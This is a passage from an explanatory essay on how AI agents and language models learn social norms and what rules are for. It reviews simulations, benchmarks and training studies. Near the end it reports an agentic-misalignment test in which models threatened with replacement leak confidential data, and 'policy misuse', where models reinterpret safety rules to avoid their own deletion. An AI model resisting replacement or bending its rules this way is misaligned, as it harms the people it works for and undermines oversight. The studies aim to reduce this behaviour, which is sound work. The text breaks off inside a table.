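The agents can also fire a "punishing beam", which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. The researchers trained separate populations under three sets of rules. With no taboo, firing the beam only lost points. With a taboo on the poisonous berry, an agent that ate one changed colour in the other agents' view, and whoever hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The third set of rules added an identical taboo on a single harmless berry.

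Agents benefited from the taboo on the poisonous berry. They can learn much more easily from a penalty than from the poison, because the penalty can come long before the poison takes effect and takes away as much reward as nearly nine berries provide. Surprisingly, the pointless taboo also helped. Populations with both taboos learned to punish breaches and avoid forbidden berries faster and more stably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning, even though the extra taboo put a good food off limits.

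Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Before an agent can benefit from punishing, it must learn to recognise an offender, get close and aim, and a second taboo gives it more offenders to practise on. The skill is the same whichever berry the offender ate. What an arbitrary rule forbids doesn't matter much on either account, because the rule helps by giving agents information about their neighbours in the earlier model and practice at enforcement in this one.

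The simulated environment marked the offenders and rewarded the agents that punished them, whereas members of a real community have to notice a breach, agree that it is one and find their own reasons to act. The researchers compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where an official declared the rules and private individuals enforced them. The experiment shows that an arbitrary taboo can help a group learn to enforce rules that someone else has supplied, but not how a group would arrive at such a taboo.

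It also shows how little an agent needs to know to conform. Until an agent has learned about the poison, it has no reason to treat the two taboos differently, because eating either berry risks a loss of 35 points. An agent that learned only from the penalties could always avoid the poisonous berry without learning that it is poisonous.

### Inferring the rule itself

The berry agents don't need to represent a rule in order to learn. In *Learning and sustaining shared normative systems via Bayesian rule induction in Markov games* (2024), Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan instead designed agents that assume from the start that their community shares some set of rules. These agents use Bayes' rule to infer the rules from how others behave, including when others break them.

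An invented example shows what this kind of learner can do. A newcomer to a café with three exits wonders whether people there have a rule against leaving by the bottom door. Without such a rule, a third of them would use it. Each person who leaves by another door is therefore 1/(2/3) = 1.5 times as likely to do so if the ban exists. Suppose the newcomer starts with odds of 1 to 100 for the ban, since he could have thought of many other rules. After 20 people have left by the other doors, the odds are

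1.5²⁰/100 ≈ 33 to 1

in its favour. He has reached this conclusion without seeing a single sanction or risking one himself. Good behaviour can also rule out a mistaken guess. If people do use the bottom door and nobody objects, the ban quickly becomes implausible.

The calculation has the same form as the one about the food ban with two possible purposes, but here the hypotheses are about what the rule is, not what it is for. A Bayesian learner can consider only the rules its programmer allowed, whereas a language model can in principle propose any rule it can put into words.

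### A newcomer in a strange café

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on what they call normative competence, the ability to learn through interaction which norms a community enforces and to act on them. The model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has one of 50 hidden norms, all deliberately arbitrary. When any agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on that agent for one step.

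The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it sees a picture of the café, chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. It earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 20 for breaking the norm. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer has some breaches to observe. The researchers then freeze its final guess and test it in new situations, designed so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer achieves "joint success" only if it completes the whole errand without breaking the norm.

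Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best overall, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the percentage of tests in the café that ended in joint success.

| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol, told the norm | Best human attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 84.8 | 100 |
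| Coordination | The queue bends one step to the left | 66.7 | 20.8 | 91.7 | 88 |
| Allocation | Each colour group has its own exit | 30.3 | 48.5 | 84.8 | 67 |
| All norms | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 88 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro managed 24.0 per cent, and none of the four small open models exceeded 3.3 per cent.

Sol's two columns give the most informative comparison. Telling Sol the norm reduced its failures from 56 per cent of tests to about 9 per cent, so most of its difficulty lay in finding the norm rather than following it. The human score counts only the best attempt at each norm, whereas the models' scores average over all their tests. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm, and the researchers kept the best one to confirm that people can solve the tasks, not to measure how well people usually do. The gap between 55 and 88 per cent therefore overstates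 the human advantage by an unknown amount.

The leading models applied what they had learned to buildings they had never seen, such as a library or a bank, where Opus 5 scored 51.3 per cent and Sol 40.7. They had evidently learned something more general than a safe path through one café. Reinforcement learners trained from scratch on each norm for a million steps did much worse. The better of two designs scored 12.7 per cent in the café and 2.0 elsewhere. The other completed every errand in the café when breaches and collisions carried no penalty, though it usually broke the norm on the way. With the penalties in place, both designs seem to have avoided sanctions largely by doing nothing. They spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the café tests they never moved.

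The language models' prompts included a statement that a norm might apply and an instruction to infer it, so NormGym doesn't test whether a model would look for a hidden norm without a hint.

### Learning from what happens to others

The stronger models' guesses improved rapidly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and so kept receiving evidence. Their guesses improved most after they broke the norm themselves and less after they saw another agent break it. Watching others behave correctly made almost no difference. But most human participants said they had relied either on watching others or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

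Sol, for example, believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not come within six squares of a member of another colour group. In that time it saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty, but it changed the belief only when it received a penalty itself. Every breach in NormGym brings a penalty, so a learner given this fact would have dropped the belief after the first unpunished move, and even a cautious learner would have needed only a few.

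The design of the prompts may explain part of the difference. The written memory supplied to the model lists where everyone stood during the last ten steps, whether the newcomer was penalized during those steps, and up to five of the newcomer's older penalties. Other agents' penalties appear only as red crosses in the current picture. A model could therefore consult a written record of its own mistakes, but had to spot other agents' mistakes as they happened. This doesn't explain the 173 moves, since the picture showed Sol at each step that the agents concerned had no cross, but a fuller record might have narrowed the difference.

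Models also tended to infer too many rules. Opus 5 often inferred four or more, of which 43 per cent had no basis in the norm and another 29 per cent repeated the instructions, such as to avoid collisions. In one café it correctly inferred that the queue bent to the left, but also added a required exit route and areas people must keep clear. A model that infers extra rules can still pass the test if they don't interfere with its errand, so joint success may overstate how well it has understood the norm.

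Li and colleagues also tried to train the skill in a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 of the norms for training and the other 17 for testing. In separate exercises, the model picked the true norm from a list, chose a permitted move, and judged whether another agent's move broke the norm. It improved a good deal at the exercises themselves. For example, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent.

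Little of this improvement carried over to the full test. The best training, which combined choosing moves with judging others, raised the model's rate of joint success from zero to 13.7 per cent (7 of 51 tests). The trained model still hardly changed its guesses after watching others. This shows that a model can get better at spotting breaches without getting better at learning a new community's norms, but it is weak evidence about larger models, which may have more to build on.

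### Exclusion from a debate

A red cross shows exactly who did wrong and when, but people are often less clear and may just go quiet or stop inviting someone. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) built a community that enforces its norms through silence. A small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, joins two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to discuss hard multiple-choice questions. The newcomer gets more answers right when it can read the others' reasoning, but they share it only if its message follows the community's norm. Otherwise, each replies "No response."

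The 48 norms concern the form of a message. One requires a lightning-bolt emoji, another requires the message to end with "(end)", and another replaces the word "and" with the invented word "drendal". Each run covers 50 questions. At first the newcomer mostly watches the others talk, then it gradually takes part more.

A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions largely failed to follow the norms, even when the researchers used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Its instructions didn't mention norms, only that it should find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others were unwilling to engage. The model therefore failed partly because it first had to realise that the silence meant it had broken a rule. NormGym removes that step by announcing that there may be a norm.

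Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate stage in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They compared four designs. The first edits the message to match transcripts of the established members' conversations. The second writes down the rule the members appear to follow, then applies it. The third compares accepted messages with refused ones, and the fourth reasons about what each member believes the norm to be.

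Plain editing, which never states a rule, did best on average, with agents following the norm about 61 per cent of the time. Writing down a rule first worked about as well for a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, which followed the norm 63 per cent of the time, but two small models, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3 8B, did so only 12 and 6 per cent of the time. The smaller models were evidently much better at following a pattern than at putting it into words.

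But these models' conformity was often shallow. They followed norms that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase 61 per cent of the time, but norms that required using a word an exact number of times only 17 per cent of the time. When Qwen3 8B edited from transcripts, it opened messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time where the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time. The two norms differ only in the word, so a learner that had grasped "start with the special word" should have done about equally well on both.

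### Copying habits along with the norm

In a further experiment, individual members of the community also had habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member happened to write everything in lower case. The modules copied the habits as well as the norm, whereas a competent newcomer would learn only the norm. The modules that followed the norm best also copied the habits most.

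In one run, the true norm was to include a lightning bolt. The module that reasons about other members' beliefs inferred that every response must include a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". This mixed the norm with three unrelated habits, a form of over-imitation like that of the children who copied useless steps with the puzzle box.

A newcomer that copies every feature cannot learn which ones the community requires. If messages with none of the four features get no reply and messages with all of them get one, 15 rules are possible, one for each combination of features that the community might require. If the newcomer leaves out "side" and still gets an answer, only 7 rules remain. Leaving out "velmish" as well reduces them to 3, and leaving out the star reduces them to 1. Three messages would then be enough to identify the rule, and a run offers up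 to 150 rounds of discussion. But each omission risks exclusion, which copying everything avoids. Henrich's imaginary cook faces the same choice, except that her experiments could poison her family.

Two of the four designs had little information to keep them from over-imitating, because neither receives the messages that the community refused. Plain editing tells the model to imitate the patterns in the transcripts, and the design that writes down a rule works only from examples of correct use. The other two designs do receive the newcomer's own messages, and there is some evidence that they over-imitated less. Even so, the module that required all four features had instructions to look for what *every* established member did, which should have ruled out personal habits.

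Wynn and colleagues next capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or with alliterative sentences from A to Z. A newcomer that copied these habits could run out of words before it answered the question or followed the norm. The instructions mentioned the limit, so a selective learner would not have copied these habits. But accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half.

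Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying even when it hurt their performance, unlike children, who become more selective. That is the most likely explanation, especially since the models that had copied the most also had the largest falls in performance. But it is an inference from those falls rather than a direct count of copied sonnets. The habits also changed between the two experiments. Language models often use some of the wordier ones anyway, such as setting out reasoning in numbered steps, and long transcripts full of sonnets may have made a small symbol harder to notice. Counting how often each model copied the same habit with and without the word limit would settle this.

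### Two tests of the same weakness

NormGym also includes a test with irrelevant habits, and its result looks much more favourable. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. Sol kept its perfect score on six of them, and Li and colleagues report that it never mistook the habit for the norm.

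The appendix, however, shows that Sol got worse on the two norms that forbid a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. Chance may have contributed, since tests chosen for their perfect scores can be expected to produce a few lower scores when repeated. Still, the rule Sol inferred suggests that the habit hurt its performance in that case.

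The two studies come from overlapping teams at Johns Hopkins University. Their results probably differ partly because Sol is far more capable than the small models that did most of the debating. The feedback also differs, because a red cross marks one move by one agent, whereas "No response." applies to an entire message and could refer to anything in it. Li and colleagues also chose norms that Sol had already mastered, while Wynn and colleagues used many that their models found hard, and a learner is less likely to be distracted when the right answer is easy to find.

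The studies also define failure differently. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit as a failure, even when the newcomer also followed the norm. In NormGym, a newcomer that paused after every step would still pass if it finished its errand without a breach. By that standard, the module that demanded a lightning bolt, a star and two extra words would have passed, because its messages satisfied the true norm. For some of the eight norms, the habit was that everyone else left by the same door, but the newcomer could hardly have copied this habit because its instructions already specified which door to use.

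The results are therefore closer than they look. Sol can usually retain an easy norm despite a distraction, which the smaller models may not be able to do, but nobody has shown that it would ignore the irrelevant habits. Opus 5 wrote down many unsupported rules in NormGym, which had no deliberate distraction. This suggests that even the best models in these studies have some trouble telling what a community enforces from what merely happens there. Running Sol and Opus 5 through the debates, with the same habits and word limit, would be a fairer comparison.

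### Norms with nothing to understand

Real communities are also less orderly than these simulations. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that societies differ substantially in their informal rules for enforcing norms. A newcomer might therefore have to learn what counts as a sanction before it can learn from one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in NormGym the norms never change, every sanction is public and immediate, and the other agents follow a script.

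A more basic limit is that the content of these norms has no purpose. There is no reason why a queue should bend to the left or "drendal" should replace "and". A perfect score would show that a model can find out what a community enforces and conform to it, but not that it can work out why, because there is no purpose to find. A low score wouldn't show that a model is bad at working out purposes either. Knowledge of real norms might even be a handicap in these tests. Opus 5 inferred that people must keep the doorways clear, and Sol interpreted pauses as politeness. Both may have been reading familiar purposes into behaviour that had none.

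The berry world comes closer to testing whether agents learn a norm's purpose, because one of its taboos protects them and the other doesn't. Researchers could remove the poison halfway through and leave both taboos in force. An agent that knew the purpose of the protective taboo would then have a reason to eat the formerly poisonous berry whenever no other agent was near enough to punish it, and perhaps to stop punishing others for eating it. But if the other agents carried on as before, they would still mark that agent as an offender, and a test that counted only sanctions would score it below an agent that had never learned about the poison.

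## Tests of what language models take a rule to be for

Unlike the norms in NormGym, most written rules have a purpose. Lawyers have long argued about what to do when a rule's wording and its purpose lead to different answers. Psychologists have turned the lawyers' examples into experiments, and researchers now give similar cases to language models.

### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the wording settles most cases, since a car is plainly a vehicle, even if people can argue about roller skates. Fuller replied by imagining patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, but Fuller thought nobody could decide whether the rule covers it without asking what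 the rule is for.

Suppose the rule exists to keep visitors from getting hurt. There are then four kinds of case.

| What happens | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A driver cuts across a lawn where children are playing | Yes | Yes |
| The patriots mount their truck on a pedestal | Yes | No |
| A rider gallops a horse through the picnickers | No | Yes |
| A family walks to the pond | No | No |

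Only the truck and horse cases can show whether a learner follows the rule's wording or its purpose, and even they test for only one purpose. If the rule is meant to keep the park quiet, a fast electric car may not defeat that purpose, but a man with a loudspeaker will.

An ambulance is another kind of exception. It violates the wording of the rule and slightly endangers pedestrians on the path, but people let it in because saving a life matters more. A learner could judge this case correctly just by knowing what ambulances do, without knowing why the park bans vehicles.

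People give weight to both a rule's wording and its purpose. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports a survey in 15 countries in which people tended to put a rule's letter before its spirit, though how strongly they did so varied a great deal. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the cases, a law against driving with any trace of alcohol on the breath, which legislators passed to prevent accidents. A driver who has just used mouthwash breaks only the law's wording, while one who has taken ecstasy defeats only its purpose. *Rule is a dual character concept* (Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen, 2023) reports that when someone breaks a rule's wording but has done nothing blameworthy, people split about evenly on whether he broke the rule.

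People can follow a rule's wording even when they understand its purpose. Legal experts in Hannikainen's research kept closer to the wording than other people did, and so did players in a game that rewarded them for matching a partner they couldn't talk to. People who disagree about what a rule is for can often still agree on what its words mean, so the wording makes it easier to coordinate. Someone who says the memorial truck breaks the rule may therefore know exactly why the rule exists. A better test of what she knows is to keep the wording the same, vary whether the purpose is at stake, and see if her answers change.

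### When people accept queue-jumping

The rule against skipping a queue has many everyday exceptions. Awad and colleagues described 25 attempts to skip a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and analysed 301 people's judgments of them. They point out that a customer who wants tap water can usually go straight to the counter, while one buying a soda can't, even if both would take equally long to serve.

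No single strict rule that everyone shares would explain this, such as a rule that skipping is fine for anyone who doesn't want what the queue is for. Under such a rule, verdicts would be nearly unanimous, but the share of people who accepted a case varied much more gradually. Some of that variation may come from people drawing the line in different places, since each participant could answer only yes or no.

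The participants also estimated how much each person in the queue would gain or lose, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation skipped it. Their answers about everyone skipping correlated most strongly with their verdicts. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, had proposed that people often judge an action by imagining that everybody felt free to do it, which they call universalization. The queue would move a little more slowly if everyone who wanted tap water went straight to the counter, but there would be no queue if everyone who wanted to buy something did. The answer depends on how one describes the situation, however, because few people want a second soda but nearly everyone in a deli wants to buy something.

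Awad and colleagues treat rules as mental shortcuts. Following "Wait your turn" takes almost no thought and usually gives a good result. In unusual cases people think harder, either about the consequences or about what everyone concerned could agree to. Universalization tests for agreement by showing when someone claims a privilege that he couldn't grant to everyone else.

These ratings are weak evidence about how people reason, because someone who already disapproves of an action may say for that reason that it would be disastrous if everyone did it. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) used a measure that didn't depend on such ratings. Participants judged agents who left a queue for water to reach it sooner, in a virtual world built for the study. This world was much like the video game in Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine's earlier study, *Flexibility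 in moral cognition*. The researchers simulated what would happen if every agent headed straight for the water, and the result, together with measures of welfare and harm, helped to predict participants' judgements.

People can hardly run the full simulation in their heads. As *How do People Universalize?* points out, each person in a world without queues would be planning around everyone else's plans, so people presumably use some simpler method. The evidence for universalization also comes from English-speaking residents of the United States, according to *How universal is universalization?*

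The method works only when people can foresee the consequences. A Yasawan woman who didn't know that moray eel can carry a toxin might ask herself what would happen if every pregnant woman felt free to eat it, and she would foresee no harm. The queue studies explain how people find exceptions to rules whose effects they can picture, but not to many of the norms whose purposes are hardest to discover.

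### Models and exceptions in 2022

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, turned this research into a test for language models. They gave each model 148 short stories about three rules, asked whether breaking the rule would be acceptable in each story, and compared its answers with the majority view of human participants. About 88 per cent of people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the deli queue, for example, but only 5 per cent would let someone skip an airport queue for a flight that leaves in three hours. Other stories concerned damage to a neighbour's property.

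The researchers invented the third rule, which forbids children at a summer camp to "cannonball" into the pool. In some stories the camp made the rule because splashes ruined the artwork beside the pool, and in others because the noise distracted the children making the artwork. A small child who makes a big splash but little noise is a problem only if the rule protects the artwork. This tests purpose better than the park rule, which has a single purpose, because the wording stays fixed while the purpose changes.

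The best-known model in the study was OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Jin and colleagues first asked it directly for a verdict. They then used a method they called MoralCoT, which asked about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before asking for the verdict. The table gives F1 scores, which combine a model's accuracy on the "yes" and "no" cases, with 100 as a perfect score.

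| Method | All stories | Queue | Property | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.4 | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Always answering "no" | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

The extra questions helped a great deal with queues but very little with the pool. One possible reason is that InstructGPT's training data included many descriptions of queues but none of this pool. The evidence for this is thin because there were only 28 pool stories and the scores changed by several points when the researchers reworded the prompt.

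InstructGPT did worst when asked whether an action fitted the purpose behind the rule. It scored 36.6, below the 41.5 for random guessing, although it comfortably beat guessing on who would gain and who would lose. In 79 per cent of its explanations, it quoted the literal rule without mentioning the new circumstances. It even judged that cannonballing was forbidden on a day with no art class. InstructGPT dates from 2022, and newer models do much better at taking a stated purpose into account.

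### Remembered answers

A model that gives the right answer about the park may only be repeating an answer from its training data. Philosophers have discussed the rule since 1958, and psychologists have put their test stories and results online. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) test this objection in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, and the August 2026 version of their paper covers 13 models. They compare the problem to an exam that repeats the homework questions, where a good mark could come from learning or from memory.

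They used four rules, including the one about vehicles in the park, and for each rule four cases like those in the first table. They then rewrote the published stories. In one, a blind man with a guide dog in a restaurant that bans dogs became a disabled man with a service dog. They gave either the old or the new set to 115 people and to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. The models' training data ended by May 2024, before the new stories were online. The people and the models rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the character broke the rule.

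All four models took both wording and purpose into account in the new stories. For both people and models, breaking the wording affected ratings less in the new stories than in the old ones. It raised people's ratings by 3.1 points in the old stories and 2.8 in the new ones. For the models, the effect fell from between 3.1 and 4.2 points to between 2.6 and 3.5, while the effect of purpose grew. The researchers had expected no difference between the two sets of stories, so the models couldn't have learned this difference from published results.

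That is good evidence against word-for-word memorization but weaker evidence against looser memorization, because the new stories stay close to the old ones. For instance, one new story replaces a naughty pet monkey with a squawking parrot, and a model that had memorized the monkey story could give the same answer for the parrot. A stronger test would use rules and purposes that don't resemble any published story.

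The control also soon stopped working, because the new stories were online too by the time Nunes and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. With these models they checked instead whether the results held under changes that shouldn't matter, such as different instructions or a reversed rating scale. The effects of wording and purpose remained after every change. Correlations with people's ratings were at least 0.78, with a median of 0.91.

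Another of their tests looked for signs that models copy published results. In an earlier experiment, people who had to answer within four seconds relied more on a rule's purpose than people who had to wait 15 seconds. Under time pressure, people were 39 percentage points more likely to judge a rule broken if its purpose had been defeated, compared with 24 points after the wait. Telling a model that it has four seconds doesn't change how long it computes, because it answers with a single digit either way. The instruction therefore shouldn't affect a model that applies the concept of a rule, but a model that copies published results should show the human pattern.

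The time-pressure instruction had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Claude 3 Opus gave purpose less weight under time pressure, whereas people give it more. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash also gave it more weight, and Nunes and colleagues accept that this similarity to people is a reason to worry about memorisation. Role-play could also explain the similarity, since some of the prompts told the model that it was a participant in a study, and a model playing a hurried participant might reasonably answer as one would.

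The most recent round of tests covered GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other models that can reason at length before they answer. Both wording and purpose affected every model's verdicts, however much reasoning the researchers allowed. For most models the amount of reasoning made no detectable difference, though Sonnet 5 gave wording somewhat less weight when it reasoned more. In a small sample of written reasoning that the researchers read, the models tended to focus on the wording even when only the purpose was at issue, and they seldom mentioned the purpose. If that holds in a larger sample, a model's written reasoning would be a poor guide to whether purpose affects its verdicts.

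The main limit of these experiments is that the stories state the rule's purpose. A model reads that the restaurant banned dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers, and then has to apply that reason to a parrot. Applying a stated purpose is hard enough that InstructGPT did it badly, but it is much easier than working out an unstated one.

### Loopholes, contracts and rulebooks

Someone who exploits a loophole follows the wording of a rule to defeat its purpose, for example by riding a horse through a park that bans vehicles because a horse isn't a vehicle. Nunes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Murthy and colleagues in which language models distinguished loopholes from outright breaches about as well as people did. Recognising a loophole requires some grasp of what the rule is for, but a model that can recognise one wouldn't necessarily refuse to use it.

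Models are less reliable when they interpret legal language. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared their yes-or-no answers with people's on 138 questions based on real insurance contracts, and concluded that training on huge amounts of text is not enough to prepare a model for this work. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which reviews research on how models reason about language, reports that the leading models agree with people to some extent and are less easily swayed by how a question is framed than small models are, but still sometimes give implausible answers. Both works concern what words ordinarily mean, such as whether "vehicle" covers a wheelchair, and a model could be poor at judging that but still know why a park bans vehicles.

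Developers also use models to judge whether an AI system has followed its own rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instructed five models to read such rules either broadly or narrowly, then compared the results with the verdicts they gave without that instruction. Most leaned towards broad readings, but this varied by rule. They read a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity broadly, while most read one about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. A judge who thinks about purpose might well treat the two rules differently, because missing a threat to humanity does more harm than missing a toxic remark. The verdicts alone aren't enough to tell whether the models reasoned this way or followed habits they picked up in training.

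How a model applies a rule can also depend on the surrounding text. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether a behaviour broke a rule, first showing them that rule alone and then the complete set. The rate of reported breaches changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, and nearly always fell. One of the affected rules requires an AI system to respect both the letter and the spirit of its instructions.

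Some of this leniency could be sensible, since lawyers also read a clause together with the clauses around it, and a request to be brief means less next to a request to be thorough. But that doesn't easily explain why nearly every change is in the same direction. A simpler explanation is that a model processes each rule less thoroughly when it is given dozens. If so, a model that handles the park rule well in a short story might handle it worse as item 40 in a list of by-laws.

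### What text adds to behaviour

A language model has one large advantage over someone who only watches people, because it can read statements of norms. Such statements are the most direct evidence of a norm, and people seldom make them in daily life. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that obeying a prohibition usually involves no visible action. On a hot beach, an observer will see many people eating ice cream and many queueing for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. He will also see nobody pushing in, but he can't tell that apart from the countless other things nobody there is doing.

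People constantly state norms in writing, often with a reason, so the limits on inferring goals from conduct alone matter less for a learner that can also read. No amount of watching Yasawan women avoid moray eel would reveal the risk of ciguatera poisoning, but a model can read about it in the study by Henrich and Henrich. Repeating their explanation is not evidence that the model could have worked it out itself. Someone needs to know whether it can do that before asking it about a norm that nobody has studied.

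A second objection is that most writing about norms mainly records stated reasons, because it comes from people who follow the norms or from visitors who asked those people for an explanation. Before the Henrichs did their work, a model trained on everything the Yasawan women had said about the taboos would have read that shark gives a baby rough skin. Training a model to predict text does not particularly favor the toxin explanation over the rough-skin one, since people give both.

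The best reply is that, besides explanations of norms, the written record covers which fish carry toxins, what the toxins do to a foetus, where the fish live and what people there eat. A model could in principle combine such facts, as the Henrichs did, even where every stated reason for a norm is wrong. But models may not do this without prompting, because a popular explanation may appear in a thousand documents, while the facts that undermine it appear in a toxicology journal that never mentions the taboo.

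Researchers can also use software to search ethnographic writing for the purposes of norms, for example by counting words about sharing, loyalty or courage in descriptions of many societies. Such counts can show that the same ideas come up around norms in places that had little contact with each other, but not what a writer claimed about those ideas. "The taboo protects the baby" and "nobody thinks the taboo protects the baby" contain nearly the same words. Counts also mix the villagers' vocabulary with the ethnographer's. Even a program that interpreted every sentence correctly would measure what people associate with a norm, not why the norm survived.

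### A test with an unpublished answer

A test that met both objections would use a norm whose function researchers have established but not yet published. Suppose a team has measured toxins in the fish around an island and compared the results with the local taboos. Before publishing, the team gives a model a description of the island, the list of forbidden foods and the villagers' explanations, but not the measurements. The tests using the invented pool rule and the rewritten restaurant stories are less demanding, because their questions include the purpose.

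The team should ask the model for predictions that can be checked, such as which of the forbidden fish are dangerous, in which season, and whether the same species would be safe from another reef, because asking why the taboo exists would reward a plausible story. It should also include some taboos that appear to protect nobody, so that a model loses marks if it finds a wise purpose in every custom. The team should then repeat the test with one fact changed, for instance with the island moved to waters without the organism that produces the toxin. A model that reasons from the facts will change its answer, while one that recognises the type of story will probably keep it. The model's answers could fairly be compared with those of anthropologists given the same file.

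A model that has read about Fiji might guess correctly because the island resembles Yasawa. Human experts also reason by analogy, but a correct guess made this way would provide little evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of norms. The test also stops working once someone publishes the answer.

Training a model only on text written before a discovery would avoid the need for secrecy. One possible case is the Latin American practice of adding ash to maize. A model could read the cooks' recipes and doctors' descriptions of pellagra, but nothing about niacin. But older text also lacks much of the chemistry that a human scientist would need to solve the problem, so the model could fail either because it reasoned badly or because nobody could have found the answer from what it had read.

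## Training experiments that give models the reasons for rules

A developer usually knows why it wrote a rule for its language model, and it can include the reason in training so the model doesn't have to infer it. Two studies published in May 2026 tested whether including reasons changes how models behave in situations their training didn't cover.

Developers set out such rules in a model specification, a document describing how a model should behave and sometimes why. They usually teach the rules by fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on sample conversations in which an assistant follows them. But the same good behaviour can fit several purposes, so the model may generalise from the examples in a way nobody intended.

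### The cheese experiment

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage to the usual training process, after the model learns to predict ordinary text and before it is fine-tuned on sample conversations. In this stage, the model learns to predict machine-written documents that discuss the specification, such as memos, research reports and blog posts. The researchers intend the documents to teach the model what the rules are and why they exist, and the conversations to teach it to act on them.

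The researchers demonstrated the method with sample conversations in which an assistant stated preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because the preferred cheeses are cheap and easy to find, because they are associated with America, or for no further reason. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. For each specification, they trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on documents about it. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

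The two models expressed different values on other subjects. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on both the documents and the cheese conversations produced these values more strongly than training on the documents alone.

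According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to explicitly present the preference as a consequence of the value. It wasn't enough for both to appear in the same training data.

This is good evidence that an explanation can determine how a model extends a behaviour, but not that the model can discover a purpose, because the researchers invented and supplied both explanations. Training would presumably work just as well with a stated reason that misses a norm's selected function, so a model trained on documents about rough skin and smelly joints would extend the Yasawan taboos to fit those reasons.

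### Reasons compared with more rules

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem called agentic misalignment. In the test, a model handling a company's email learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations in which the model had no tools and no company to run.

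With the extra documents and fine-tuning, misaligned choices fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B, two open models from Alibaba. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent. But the advantage shrank with much more fine-tuning data. With up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero with or without the documents. The test had become too easy to distinguish the methods, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed rather than teach something that examples cannot.

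The researchers then compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. They made the two longer specifications equal in length and used the same amount of training data for all three.

Both additions reduced misaligned choices and what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For example, The Decoder describes models that treated their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was supposedly meant to prevent.

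| Specification used in training | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
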